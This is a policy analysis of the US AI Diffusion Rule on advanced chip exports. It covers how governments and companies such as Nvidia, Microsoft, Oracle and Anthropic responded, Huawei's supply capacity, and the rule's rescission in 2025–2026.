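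The official had reason to be calm, at least about the state's own purchases. The programme, the IndiaAI Mission, was buying about 10,000 processors, which would have used a fifth of India's cap if all had been H100s. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from a defence think tank in New Delhi, judged that most middle-tier countries needed less computing power than the rule allowed. Some press coverage made the rule look milder than it was. Outlook Business described the cap as 50,000 chips a year, when that was the limit for three years.

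Private plans were much larger. Reliance Industries intended to build a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia in Gujarat, and Adamson estimates that a site of that size needs several times as many chips as the country cap allowed. Such a project would have depended on validated status. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) estimates that this status would have allowed an Indian company 43,500 of the newer B200s by the end of 2025.

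Commentators were more troubled by India's place in the middle tier. The United States treated India as a major defence partner, yet it capped chip exports to India but not to Spain. *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules*, a column in The Secretariat, called this ironic given the two countries' iCET technology partnership. The columnist recalled earlier American embargoes on nuclear and space technology and guessed that Washington still saw India as defiant, but offered no evidence from US officials. The column also warned that Indian start-ups might lose access to Meta's Llama models, but the rule did not cover models with published weights, such as Llama.

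India's diplomatic position improved on 13 February, when Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a joint roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India. Bean, in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, calls that commitment "totally incongruent" with the rule. But the rule came from the previous administration, so the contradiction shows that American priorities had changed, not that BIS had misjudged India's diversion risk.

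Indian and American officials discussed the rule with companies, lawyers and researchers at a meeting in India on 10 April. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, report that an executive at an American chip company expected India to exceed its cap soon, because the cap allowed only about 17,000 next-generation chips. Their summary still calls the policy's rationale, which included stopping chip trafficking, "sound". They recommend setting caps according to a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. They also recommend simplifying the requirements, because most of the relevant firms already had safeguards against trafficking.

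A cap based on population would have been far larger for India, but population measures need and doesn't help officials judge the risk of smuggling. The point about safeguards is reasonable for large cloud providers but weaker for buyers like the Mumbai drug company that reportedly sent servers to Russia.

### Israel

Israel's Ministry of Defense made the clearest official complaint about sovereignty. "We are gradually losing our security independence," Lieutenant Colonel Elad Dvir, the head of its AI branch, told a subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. He added that the ministry was speeding up its chip purchases, according to CTech's *Israel moves swiftly to acquire AI chips before Biden export limits*. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* reports that the ministry wanted to buy the chips before it had to explain how it would use them.

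A military can have good reasons to keep such information from an ally, and nothing suggests that Israel intended to pass the chips on. But a licence can prevent diversion only if officials learn who will use the chips and for what, so exempting buyers who preferred not to say would have defeated the purpose of licensing.

The subcommittee's chair, Orit Farkash Hacohen, said Israel's ranking reflected "a lack of trust in our cyber mechanisms and security infrastructure". She urged the government to use the 120 days before the compliance date to improve its position.

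Globes reports that people attributed Israel's ranking to the lack of a full agreement with the United States on rules to stop technology leaking to China, but it does not cite a named US official. The United States had been asking for such rules since 2021. The two countries signed a memorandum that covered export restrictions and investment monitoring, but the Israeli government of the time fell before it could conclude a full agreement, and its successor gave the matter little priority. If this explanation is right, the published criterion on measures against diversion fits Israel's place in the middle tier better than it fits the placement of most other American partners.

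In February 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the restrictions with Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, and said afterwards that the Americans planned to lift them. Globes' sources were less hopeful and expected Washington to demand regulations against leakage in return. The restrictions would probably have done little immediate damage, because most Israeli companies and institutions ordered too few chips to need a licence. The larger fear was that the 7% limit would lead American cloud companies to build their data centres elsewhere.

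### Switzerland and Poland

The Swiss and Polish governments could not find out why they had been placed in the middle tier. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* quotes an interview in which the Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked, "Are they security concerns? Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported that Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, called the decision "incomprehensible". The Polish embassy in Washington had asked for an explanation in January. By March, according to Erling of Reuters, Standerski was saying that the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason.

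Former and outgoing US officials defended the policy only in general terms. According to Outlook Business, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that managing security risks "requires trade-offs" and that the rule let allies obtain advanced technology. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to Biden, argued in April that the United States and its allies had such an advantage in computing power that "we should be careful where we send this". Neither statement is an answer to Parmelin's question. Globes suggests that Israel, Switzerland and the capped EU states all lacked laws against technology leakage, but Switzerland and Poland belong to the same four export control arrangements as Germany.

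Switzerland did tighten its export controls that spring. The Swiss Federal Council announced in *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025) that it would control emerging technologies from 1 May, to align its rules with those of its main trading partners. It cited deadlock in multilateral export control talks and did not mention American chips, so the decision was not clearly a concession, but it was the kind of measure that BIS had said it looked for in an ally.

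Neither Poland nor Switzerland was about to run out of chips. Standerski said that Poland was using less than 10% of the new limit and that the rule would not halt its AI development in 2025 or 2026, but he considered it a long-term problem (Notes from Poland, 2025). Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, already had 10,752 advanced Nvidia chips, and its operators told Swissinfo that the restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. BIS had set the caps only up to 2027, so any effect on that upgrade depended on later decisions.

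Swiss companies might have felt the cap sooner. CH++, a non-profit that promotes science and technology, warned in *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential* of a loss of "technological sovereignty". It estimated, according to Swissinfo, that the cap equalled about 16,500 of the latest chips and that Switzerland's 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of them. PISM, a Polish foreign affairs institute, expected in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that capped countries might have to import the most advanced models because they could not develop their own.

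Both governments sought a higher tier. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, discussed the curbs with Vice President JD Vance in Paris in February, and Standerski saw "a big chance" that Poland would move to the first tier. Switzerland hired the Washington firm Akin Gump to help it gain full access to AI chips. Its economic affairs secretariat confirmed the hiring in April, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

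### The EU's single market

BIS placed ten of the European Union's 27 member states in the first tier and 17 in the middle tier. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, expressed concern in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They argued that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits because it was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

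The three Baltic states were all in the middle tier. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and damage to national AI industries. In the single market, goods and companies are supposed to move between member states as they would within one country. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a German distributor selling a large number of H100s to a firm in Warsaw would have needed an American licence. A Polish company installing the same chips in Berlin would also have needed one, because its headquarters were in a middle-tier country. A French competitor could have built there without a licence, which would have given AI companies a reason to base themselves in the ten exempt member states.

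This objection also bears on diversion, because a low cap for Poland would have done little to keep chips from a smuggler who could buy them in Germany without a licence. There are no routine customs checks between the two countries, so a smuggler willing to break American law could drive the chips to Warsaw. Shipments to China would have to cross the EU's external border, and a single EU regulation on dual-use exports applies along all of it.

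BIS could have defended trusting some EU member states more than others, because national authorities issue export licences and enforce the EU's rules, and some do it better than others. But it never set out any grounds for the distinction.

### Did any government seek a higher cap?

A dissatisfied government could have offered the United States assurances in return for a cap up to twice as large. No government is publicly known to have formally requested this. Israel seems to have come closest, as Globes reported in February 2025 that the Israeli finance ministry was holding talks on "the required arrangements", apparently meaning the technology agreement that Israel had left unfinished. But Israel's stated aim was to escape the restrictions altogether.

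The other governments also wanted something different from a larger cap. Poland wanted to join the first tier and Switzerland wanted full access, but giving assurances would have left them in the middle tier. Doubling the cap would have helped the UAE little because G42's plans were so large. The UAE instead signed a separate AI agreement with the United States in May, which included a promise to align its security regulations with American ones, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

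Governments may also have hesitated over Washington's conditions. Winter-Levy told Pasquali that Washington regarded them as "responsible forms of technology development", but that they could also be seen as leverage to "extract geopolitical concessions". The rule did not specify in advance what a government would have to promise. The new administration was taking comments until 15 May, so a government had good reason to lobby for a change in the rule before accepting obligations under it.

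## What did Nvidia and other companies object to?

Governments in the middle tier mostly wanted to leave it, while the companies that sold chips and computing power there wanted BIS to remove the limits. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before its release, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2025). They warned that it would reduce American sales and drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft treated diversion as a real risk, while Nvidia and Oracle dismissed it. The AI developer Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and make it stricter.

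### Nvidia's case

Nvidia responded on 13 January 2025, the day BIS released the rule, in a blog post that Fortune (2025) called unusually blunt. In it, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret to control ordinary technology, including hardware already common in gaming PCs. He predicted that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He did not discuss whether chips were reaching China through other countries, although this concern was one of BIS's main reasons for the caps.

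The complaint about gaming hardware was only partly right. A few gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, were powerful enough to fall under the worldwide licence requirement. But Patel and colleagues point out that the exception for chips not meant for data centres let sellers ship them to middle-tier countries without notifying BIS.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, talked more about lost markets. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the US chip industry was already losing the Chinese market and that the rule would force it "to similarly retreat from the rest of the world". That was an exaggeration, because Nvidia could still have sold unlimited numbers of chips to buyers from the 18 allies, and hundreds of thousands to validated companies in a single middle-tier country.

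On 21 May, after BIS had announced the rescission, Huang called the export controls "a failure" that had cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. Those sales were lost in China, where other controls applied. Sellers never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's caps, so the caps can hardly have caused losses on that scale, although BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) presents his remark as a criticism of the rule.

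Nvidia had a lot at stake because it held more than 80% of the market for graphics processors, earned more abroad than in the United States, and got 17% of its revenue from China. But Patel and colleagues thought the rule might not reduce total chip shipments by much, because American cloud companies could buy the chips and install them at home or in allied countries. They expected Nvidia to suffer mainly because fewer chips would reach China, and doubted Western demand would make up the difference. If they were right, part of Nvidia's loss would have come from the rule working as BIS intended.

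### Nvidia's claim about diversion

In an interview on 17 May 2025, Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He said that Nvidia's newest product, a rack holding up to 72 graphics processors, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. He added that buyers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep receiving Nvidia's technology.

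The claim was wrong when he made it, because Singapore's charges over $390 million of servers were already evidence of diversion, even without a proven final destination. The argument about weight is also weak, because smugglers can ship large systems as ordinary freight with false paperwork. The servers in the Singapore case had already crossed one border, into Malaysia.

The argument that customers will monitor themselves is stronger for some customers than for others. A large cloud company that needs new chips every year would lose a lot if Nvidia or the US government cut it off, while a shell company set up for a single purchase would lose almost nothing. US prosecutors later alleged that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, in the weeks before Huang spoke. Huang may not have known about those shipments, since the indictment became public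 only in 2026, but his confidence in Nvidia's customers could not replace checks on them.

### Microsoft's case for security standards without caps

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a different position in a late February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, which The National (2025) covered on 27 February. Smith supported the requirements for secure, certified data centres, the strict duties on their operators to prevent diversion, and the restrictions on how adversaries could use advanced AI services. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department so that it could approve companies faster and enforce the rules better.

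He wanted the government to drop the caps and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier. He named the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India among the places where Microsoft and other American companies had significant data centres. He argued that customers there needed to be confident that they could buy more computing power in future, and that the caps were already undermining that confidence. This is a stronger commercial argument than Huang's, because a bank choosing a cloud provider for the next ten years might worry about a limit even if its country was far from reaching it.

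Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it in the United States, and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. The rule would have helped Microsoft in some ways. Patel and colleagues call it "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, because these companies could probably obtain universal validated status while many foreign rivals faced tighter limits. But they calculated that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would bring the company right up to the rule's geographic limits.

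Smith's proposal would therefore have suited Microsoft well, because it would have removed the limits on the company's expansion while preserving its advantage over smaller rivals that would struggle to meet the security standards. Microsoft's benefit does not make the proposal a bad one, since those standards were the part of the rule most likely to reduce leaks from large data centres.

Under the rule, however, companies that did not meet the standards could still import advanced chips through the country cap or the low-volume exception, although Smith wrote that the standards kept chips away from them. If BIS had only abolished the cap, officials would have presumed approval for these buyers with no fixed limit on the total. To prevent diversion, Smith's version would have needed either validation for every large buyer or much more careful licensing.

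### Oracle's case against the whole approach

Oracle attacked the rule before BIS published it. In December 2024, its executive vice president Ken Glueck wrote in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the Clipper Chip had been the worst government technology idea in history "until now", and that the draft rule would hand most of the world's advanced AI deployments to China (Glueck, 2024). He criticised the draft again on 5 January. The draft exempted 20 allies and gave companies 60 days to comply, while the final rule exempted 18 and gave them 120 days.

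Glueck (2025) called concerns about diversion "unfounded" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. He argued that suppliers controlled the chips tightly and that cloud providers watched them closely because the chips earned them money. He also argued that data centres large enough to train the leading models used too much electricity to hide. He would have restricted only the largest clusters and a few dangerous uses, such as weapons development.

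Glueck was probably right that nobody could quietly remove a dangerous number of chips from an American cloud company. But the largest alleged diversions involved servers that Southeast Asian companies had bought, and his argument does not cover those buyers. The size of frontier data centres also doesn't help much against smuggling in small shipments.

His reasoning supports approving well-run American providers in advance, which is what universal validated status was for. Oracle objected to the requirement that applicants meet FedRAMP High, a standard the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. Glueck said most commercial data centres, even in the United States, did not meet it and had no reason to.

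He also rightly pointed out that the draft cited two US government assessments of security threats, neither of which mentioned Saudi Arabia or the UAE in connection with AI. Those assessments were not meant to rank countries by diversion risk, so the omission does not show that the two countries were safe. But it is consistent with the final rule, which included no published finding on either country.

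Glueck was much less careful elsewhere, writing that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80%. The caps did not apply in first-tier countries, and Patel and colleagues found that these countries, mainly the United States, had most of the existing and planned AI data centre capacity.

Patel and colleagues thought that, of the big American cloud companies, Oracle would lose the most, because its foreign data centres put it far over the limits. It would have had to build much more in the United States or scale back its plans abroad, including its large investment in Malaysia. The company has continued to oppose controls on its foreign business, with Glueck (2026) warning in *How we win* that the United States would fall to second place in AI if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

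### Could Huawei have supplied the middle tier?

Huang, Smith and Glueck all predicted that capped countries would buy Chinese technology instead. Huang told the House committee that Huawei was rapidly expanding its work on AI data centres in third countries. On 28 May, while criticising the restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 to China, he said it was "clearly wrong" to assume that China could not make AI chips (Fortune, 2025). China could make them, but to take over the market in middle-tier countries it also needed enough to export.

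In June 2025, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He put capacity "at or below" that number and expected "most or all" of the chips to go to companies in China, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. By comparison, the research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia had shipped at least two million AI chips to its largest customers. Kessler was defending the controls he enforced, so he had a reason to prefer a low figure, but he also warned against a "false sense of security", saying China was catching up quickly.

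Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading chip, at 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, or 79% of an H100's. If Huawei had made 200,000 of these chips and exported them all, it would have supplied about 158,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the caps of three countries combined. Divided among 120 middle-tier countries, that is about 1,300 each, fewer than a single buyer could get from Nvidia every year under the low-volume exception.

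Huawei looked for foreign customers on a small scale in 2025, offering a few thousand of its older 910B chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, and approaching a university in Abu Dhabi. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips* reports limited interest and no final deals. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI programme that would run on Ascend chips, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks cited the news as a reason to repeal the rule. The deputy minister's office then retracted her remarks about Huawei, and the company told Fortune (2025) that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

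These failed sales only partly test the companies' prediction. BIS dropped the caps before any country reached one, so buyers did not have to look for alternatives to Nvidia. BIS also discouraged buyers from choosing Huawei's Ascend chips by issuing guidance that, as Mondaq summarises it, using them anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Demand for Huawei's chips would surely have been higher with the caps in force.

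But Huawei would still have had very few chips to sell. Chinese companies were so short of computing power that some were buying smuggled Nvidia chips, and they would have competed with any foreign customer for Huawei's output. Huang's two main claims are therefore hard to reconcile, because if China had enough chips to supply the world, smugglers would not have found such a large market there.

A capped country would also have had better options than Huawei. Its companies could apply for validated status, rent computing power from an American provider, or buy Nvidia chips below the control threshold, which did not count towards the cap. According to Anthropic's comparison, Huawei's 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, although that would have mattered less in the Gulf, where energy is plentiful.

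Huawei is in a stronger position in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year and that China's largest technology companies now buy its Ascend 950PR ahead of other chips. Huang has confirmed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Huawei has also announced plans to sell Ascend chips in South Korea and Malaysia this year. According to a Korean report cited by TrendForce, this was a sign that Huawei finally had enough chips to export.

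Even so, $12 billion is small compared with the needs of the whole middle tier. It would buy 480,000 H100s at about $25,000 each, slightly fewer than the combined caps of ten countries. This is only a rough guide, because Huawei may charge more or less for the same computing power. Most of the revenue also appears to come from China.

Huawei therefore could not have supplied the middle tier in 2025, and probably not by the end of 2027, when the caps were due to expire. It might have won particular projects, especially where a government wanted a supplier that Washington could not control. Smith's version of the argument is stronger than Huang's because he considered a longer period. He compared the situation with 5G, where Chinese companies built their position over years. If BIS had kept renewing the caps while Huawei's output grew, more countries would have had reason to switch to Huawei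 and been able to do so.

### Anthropic's case for a stricter rule

Anthropic filed its comment on 29 April 2025. It expected extremely powerful AI systems as soon as late 2026 or 2027, so it considered the next few years decisive and opposed pausing the rule, even to revise it. It warned that a delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips through third countries. Its main example was a rush of orders for the H20, but Chinese buyers had been placing those orders legally. A better example is the shipments that prosecutors later alleged took place in the weeks before the 15 May deadline.

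The company proposed three changes:

- BIS should lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s, an order worth roughly $40 million, that a middle-tier buyer could receive without review. Anthropic did not suggest a number and left it to the four departments that reviewed validated end users.
- Countries with strong data centre security and technology controls should be able to move up a tier. Countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies.
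- BIS should get more money and staff for enforcement.

The second proposal would have addressed a weakness in the rule, because BIS had given every middle-tier country the same cap regardless of risk. Under Anthropic's plan, a risky country would have had to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. But Anthropic did not propose a way for officials to decide which countries were risky.

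Lowering the limit on small orders would have made it harder to build up a large stock of chips through several shell companies, but it would have had little effect on the biggest known cases, in which single companies received far more than 1,700 chips.

Some of Anthropic's evidence did not support its case. Anthropic mentioned smugglers who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump or packed graphics cards with live lobsters, but the article it cites for the pregnancy bump describes about 200 Intel processors for ordinary PCs. It also cited 53,000 banned chips that went to China through a South Korean company for $12 million. At about $226 each, these cannot have been advanced AI chips, which cost around a hundred times as much. Anthropic also said that prosecutors in Singapore had traced the $390 million of servers to DeepSeek, but the charges did not specify the servers' final destination.

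Nvidia replied by mocking the first two stories. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about heavy, sensitive electronics being smuggled in baby bumps or with lobsters, and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators. Both stories came from press reports, and the second did involve Nvidia graphics cards. In the remarks Nolan quotes, Nvidia did not address Anthropic's more serious points about shell companies and the Singapore case. Anthropic said it stood by its submission and that national security mattered more than any one company's interests.

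Anthropic had interests of its own. It competes with Chinese developers and buys a great deal of computing power, which it said American AI companies could not get enough of at the time. It argued that there were too few chips and too little electrical equipment to build data centres both at home and abroad, and that the caps would keep construction in the United States. That would have helped Anthropic as a customer and hurt Nvidia as a seller.

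### The public comments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments on the rule. The submissions from industry and research groups show where those groups disagreed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, asked for a "significant rethink" of the rule. It had already complained to President Biden in a joint letter with SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking tools, according to Virtualization Review (2025). In its comment, the association objected that India and Luxembourg had the same cap, that companies would apply early for more chips than they needed to block competitors, and that replacing a broken chip would use up part of a country's cap.

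The association mainly proposed replacing the new list of allies with the older country groups A:5 and A:6. That would have freed India, Switzerland, Poland and Israel from the caps and left the UAE and Saudi Arabia under them. It would also have exempted Singapore, where prosecutors had just brought the server case. The association called the countries in these groups "low-risk", but BIS had not drawn up the groups to predict where smugglers would send AI chips.

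Chip companies and cloud companies both disliked the rule, for nearly opposite reasons. The chip association thought universal validated status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud providers and hurt smaller ones. It added that customers could use AI chips without possessing them, which chip companies could not control. In a separate government consultation on AI policy, Google asked officials to avoid "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers, according to Just Security. OpenAI proposed in the same consultation that the government keep export controls and update the rule to promote American AI abroad.

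European companies cared most about equal treatment. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association representing more than 45,000 businesses, asked BIS to treat the EU as a single unit and put every member state in the first tier. It stressed the single market and trust between allies, and did not discuss how chips might be diverted from Europe to China.

Comments from research groups covered a wider range of issues. A comment published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers needed to spread their models worldwide because developers learn from how people use their models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) considered how export controls could support a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. The institute submitted this response on 14 May, the day after BIS announced it would rescind the rule.

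The clearest disagreement was over the limit on how much computing power small orders could include without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, while the chip association thought the existing one would soon be out of date because some of its members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP in two years. A hospital or university buying the same number of chips in 2027 as in 2025 could have gone over the limit. But smugglers also needed fewer of the newer chips to move the same computing power, and raising the limit to keep up with new products would have let more computing power through without a licence.

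The association also wanted the exception to cover purchases through distributors. It reasoned that manufacturers usually know who the final customer is, because they have to design a system around that customer's power supply and network. But a supplier can be wrong about its customer, as Lenovo was in the Hao Global case.

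## Why was the rule rescinded in May 2025?

The Trump administration said publicly that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule because the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the countries in the middle tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not deny that smugglers were diverting chips, and it issued guidance against diversion the same day. Press reports pointed to other possible motives, including opposition from chip companies and a wish to negotiate with countries one at a time. BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but did not formally remove it until November 2026.

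### The decision in early May

Officials were still working on changes to the rule at the end of April 2025, according to *Trump administration to rescind and replace Biden-era global AI chip export curbs*, a Reuters story on techpartner.news. On 7 May, a Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that the administration planned to rescind the rule. The department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

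Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) gave 8 May as the expected date of the repeal. BIS announced the repeal on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying. President Trump arrived in Riyadh on the day of the announcement to begin a tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* had linked the rescission to Trump's Gulf trip in advance, noting that several countries in the region "have bristled at the latest restrictions". The timing alone does not show that the trip influenced the decision, because the compliance date would have forced a decision that week even if Trump had stayed in Washington. It is still suggestive, because rescinding the rule let him visit the Gulf without defending a cap on his hosts.

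### The reasons BIS gave

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and imposed burdensome requirements on companies. It also said the rule would have harmed relations with "dozens of countries" by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

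BIS gave no figures for the burden. In January it had expected the rule to add only about 800 submissions, but that number doesn't include the work of vetting customers, collecting certificates and meeting the conditions for validated status.

The diplomatic reason fits the complaints from Poland, Switzerland and the European Commission. BIS avoided the word "tier" when it sorted countries in January, but adopted its critics' use of the word in May. This objection concerns the ranking's effect on allies, however, and would apply equally if every middle-tier country were a smuggling route.

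Neither reason concerns how large the diversion risk was or whether caps would have reduced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in guidance issued that day that it was responding to "diversion schemes that BIS has identified". Four days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. The agency and the company both wanted the rule rescinded, but they disagreed about whether there was evidence of the diversion it was meant to prevent.

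### Reported and inferred motives

The Star's *Trump to revoke Biden's AI chip export curbs* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, described the repeal as part of a wider revision of chip restrictions that large technology companies and foreign governments had strongly opposed. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rewrite AI Chip Curbs Reviled by Nvidia and US Allies* (2025) named Nvidia and Oracle among the opponents. The companies got much of what they had lobbied for, and BIS's stated reasons resembled theirs, so they probably influenced the decision, though the administration may already have agreed with them.

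Bloomberg also reported that the administration might negotiate individual deals with countries, and that investment promises or wider trade and diplomatic interests could influence them. The Biden rule's published caps would have limited such deals, because a government that offered assurances could at most double its country's cap. Without the rule, Washington could offer any country any number of chips in return for whatever it wanted. The UAE signed its AI agreement with the United States that month. A desire for this freedom to negotiate fits the events well as a motive for rescinding the rule, but it is an inference, and BIS did not mention it in the press release.

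Officials also seem to have considered restricting fewer countries. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said in a comment carried by The Spokesman-Review that the administration was reportedly promising "new curbs on diversion hotspots" along with the repeal. BIS announced no such curbs on 13 May. After news of the repeal, Malaysia's trade ministry said that clear and consistent policies were essential for the technology sector.

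### Was the rule still law?

The rule had been in effect since 13 January 2025. Companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025 and with certain provisions from 15 January 2026. BIS did not amend those dates, and an agency cannot repeal a regulation with a press release, so most of the requirements legally began to apply on 15 May. Companies could ignore them in practice because Kessler had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

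One version of BIS's press release said the department had "initiated" a rescission, while another said it had "announced" one. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the department should have submitted the decision to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to submit a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it.

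The office answered in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May 2026. It treated the planned rescission and the refusal to enforce the rule as separate actions:

- The rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review. The Commerce Department confirmed that it had only begun the process and that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.
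- The refusal to enforce was itself a "rule" under the act. It applied to every company, looked to the future and suspended obligations that the regulation imposed.

The Commerce Department argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. It cited a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally, which GAO had not required the government to submit. GAO replied that the Justice Department had left people's legal obligations unchanged, whereas BIS was acting as if an entire regulation no longer existed. Commerce had also claimed that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the decision as an internal matter.

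The decision did not make BIS start enforcing the rule, but it left exporters unsure whether they could safely ignore it. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the rule because the government has five years to pursue a violation. A company could argue that it had relied on the press release, but a later administration might not accept that argument.

Earlier in 2026, BIS had sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for White House review on 26 February and withdrawn it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its list of planned regulations, the government had said this rule would rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined framework for AI exports.

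The delay also caused confusion about whether the 2023 headquarters test for Chinese buyers still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month enforcement gap might have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, and that Trump officials disputed whether there was any gap. Only about twelve and a half months had passed since BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Even if no Chinese company exploited the confusion, BIS had left exporters unsure for more than a year about one of its main controls against diversion.

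BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, just over 18 months after announcing that it would. It did so through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on publication. The same regulation removed the worldwide licence requirement and introduced new controls on remote access and on exports to five countries, so it also serves as the promised replacement, although BIS is taking comments until January 2027.

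BIS rescinded only part of the rule. It kept the exception for chip manufacturers and its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Which licence requirements apply to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India?

The new regulation restored the older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in D:4, so sellers need a licence to send them advanced chips. India is in none of these groups and is not one of the five countries that BIS added. The table shows which rules apply when an ordinary local buyer with no Chinese parent company orders the most powerful chips.

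| Period | UAE and Saudi Arabia | India |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to 14 May 2025 | Licence | No licence |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026, on paper | Licence and cap, with exceptions | Licence and cap, with exceptions |
| The same period, in practice | Licence, no cap | No licence |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence, no cap | No licence |

The rescission therefore helped Indian buyers more clearly than Gulf buyers. Indian companies avoided both the cap and the licence requirement. Emirati and Saudi companies avoided the cap but still needed official approval for their orders, and they lost the low-volume exception.

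### The guidance of 13 May 2025

BIS published three documents with the announcement. They set out what BIS would expect companies to know and check under the existing licence requirements, and created no new ones.

The first was a list of eleven warning signs of diversion, with advice on how to investigate customers. Besides the signs that a buyer had no plausible use for the chips, BIS told sellers to look for:

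- a sharp rise in a customer's purchases after the October 2022 controls;
- a company with little or no presence online, or with an English website that differed suspiciously from its version in another language;
- an address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US sanctions or export control list;
- a virtual office or law office given as the place where the chips would be used;
- a cloud provider that could not confirm that none of its users had their headquarters in China.

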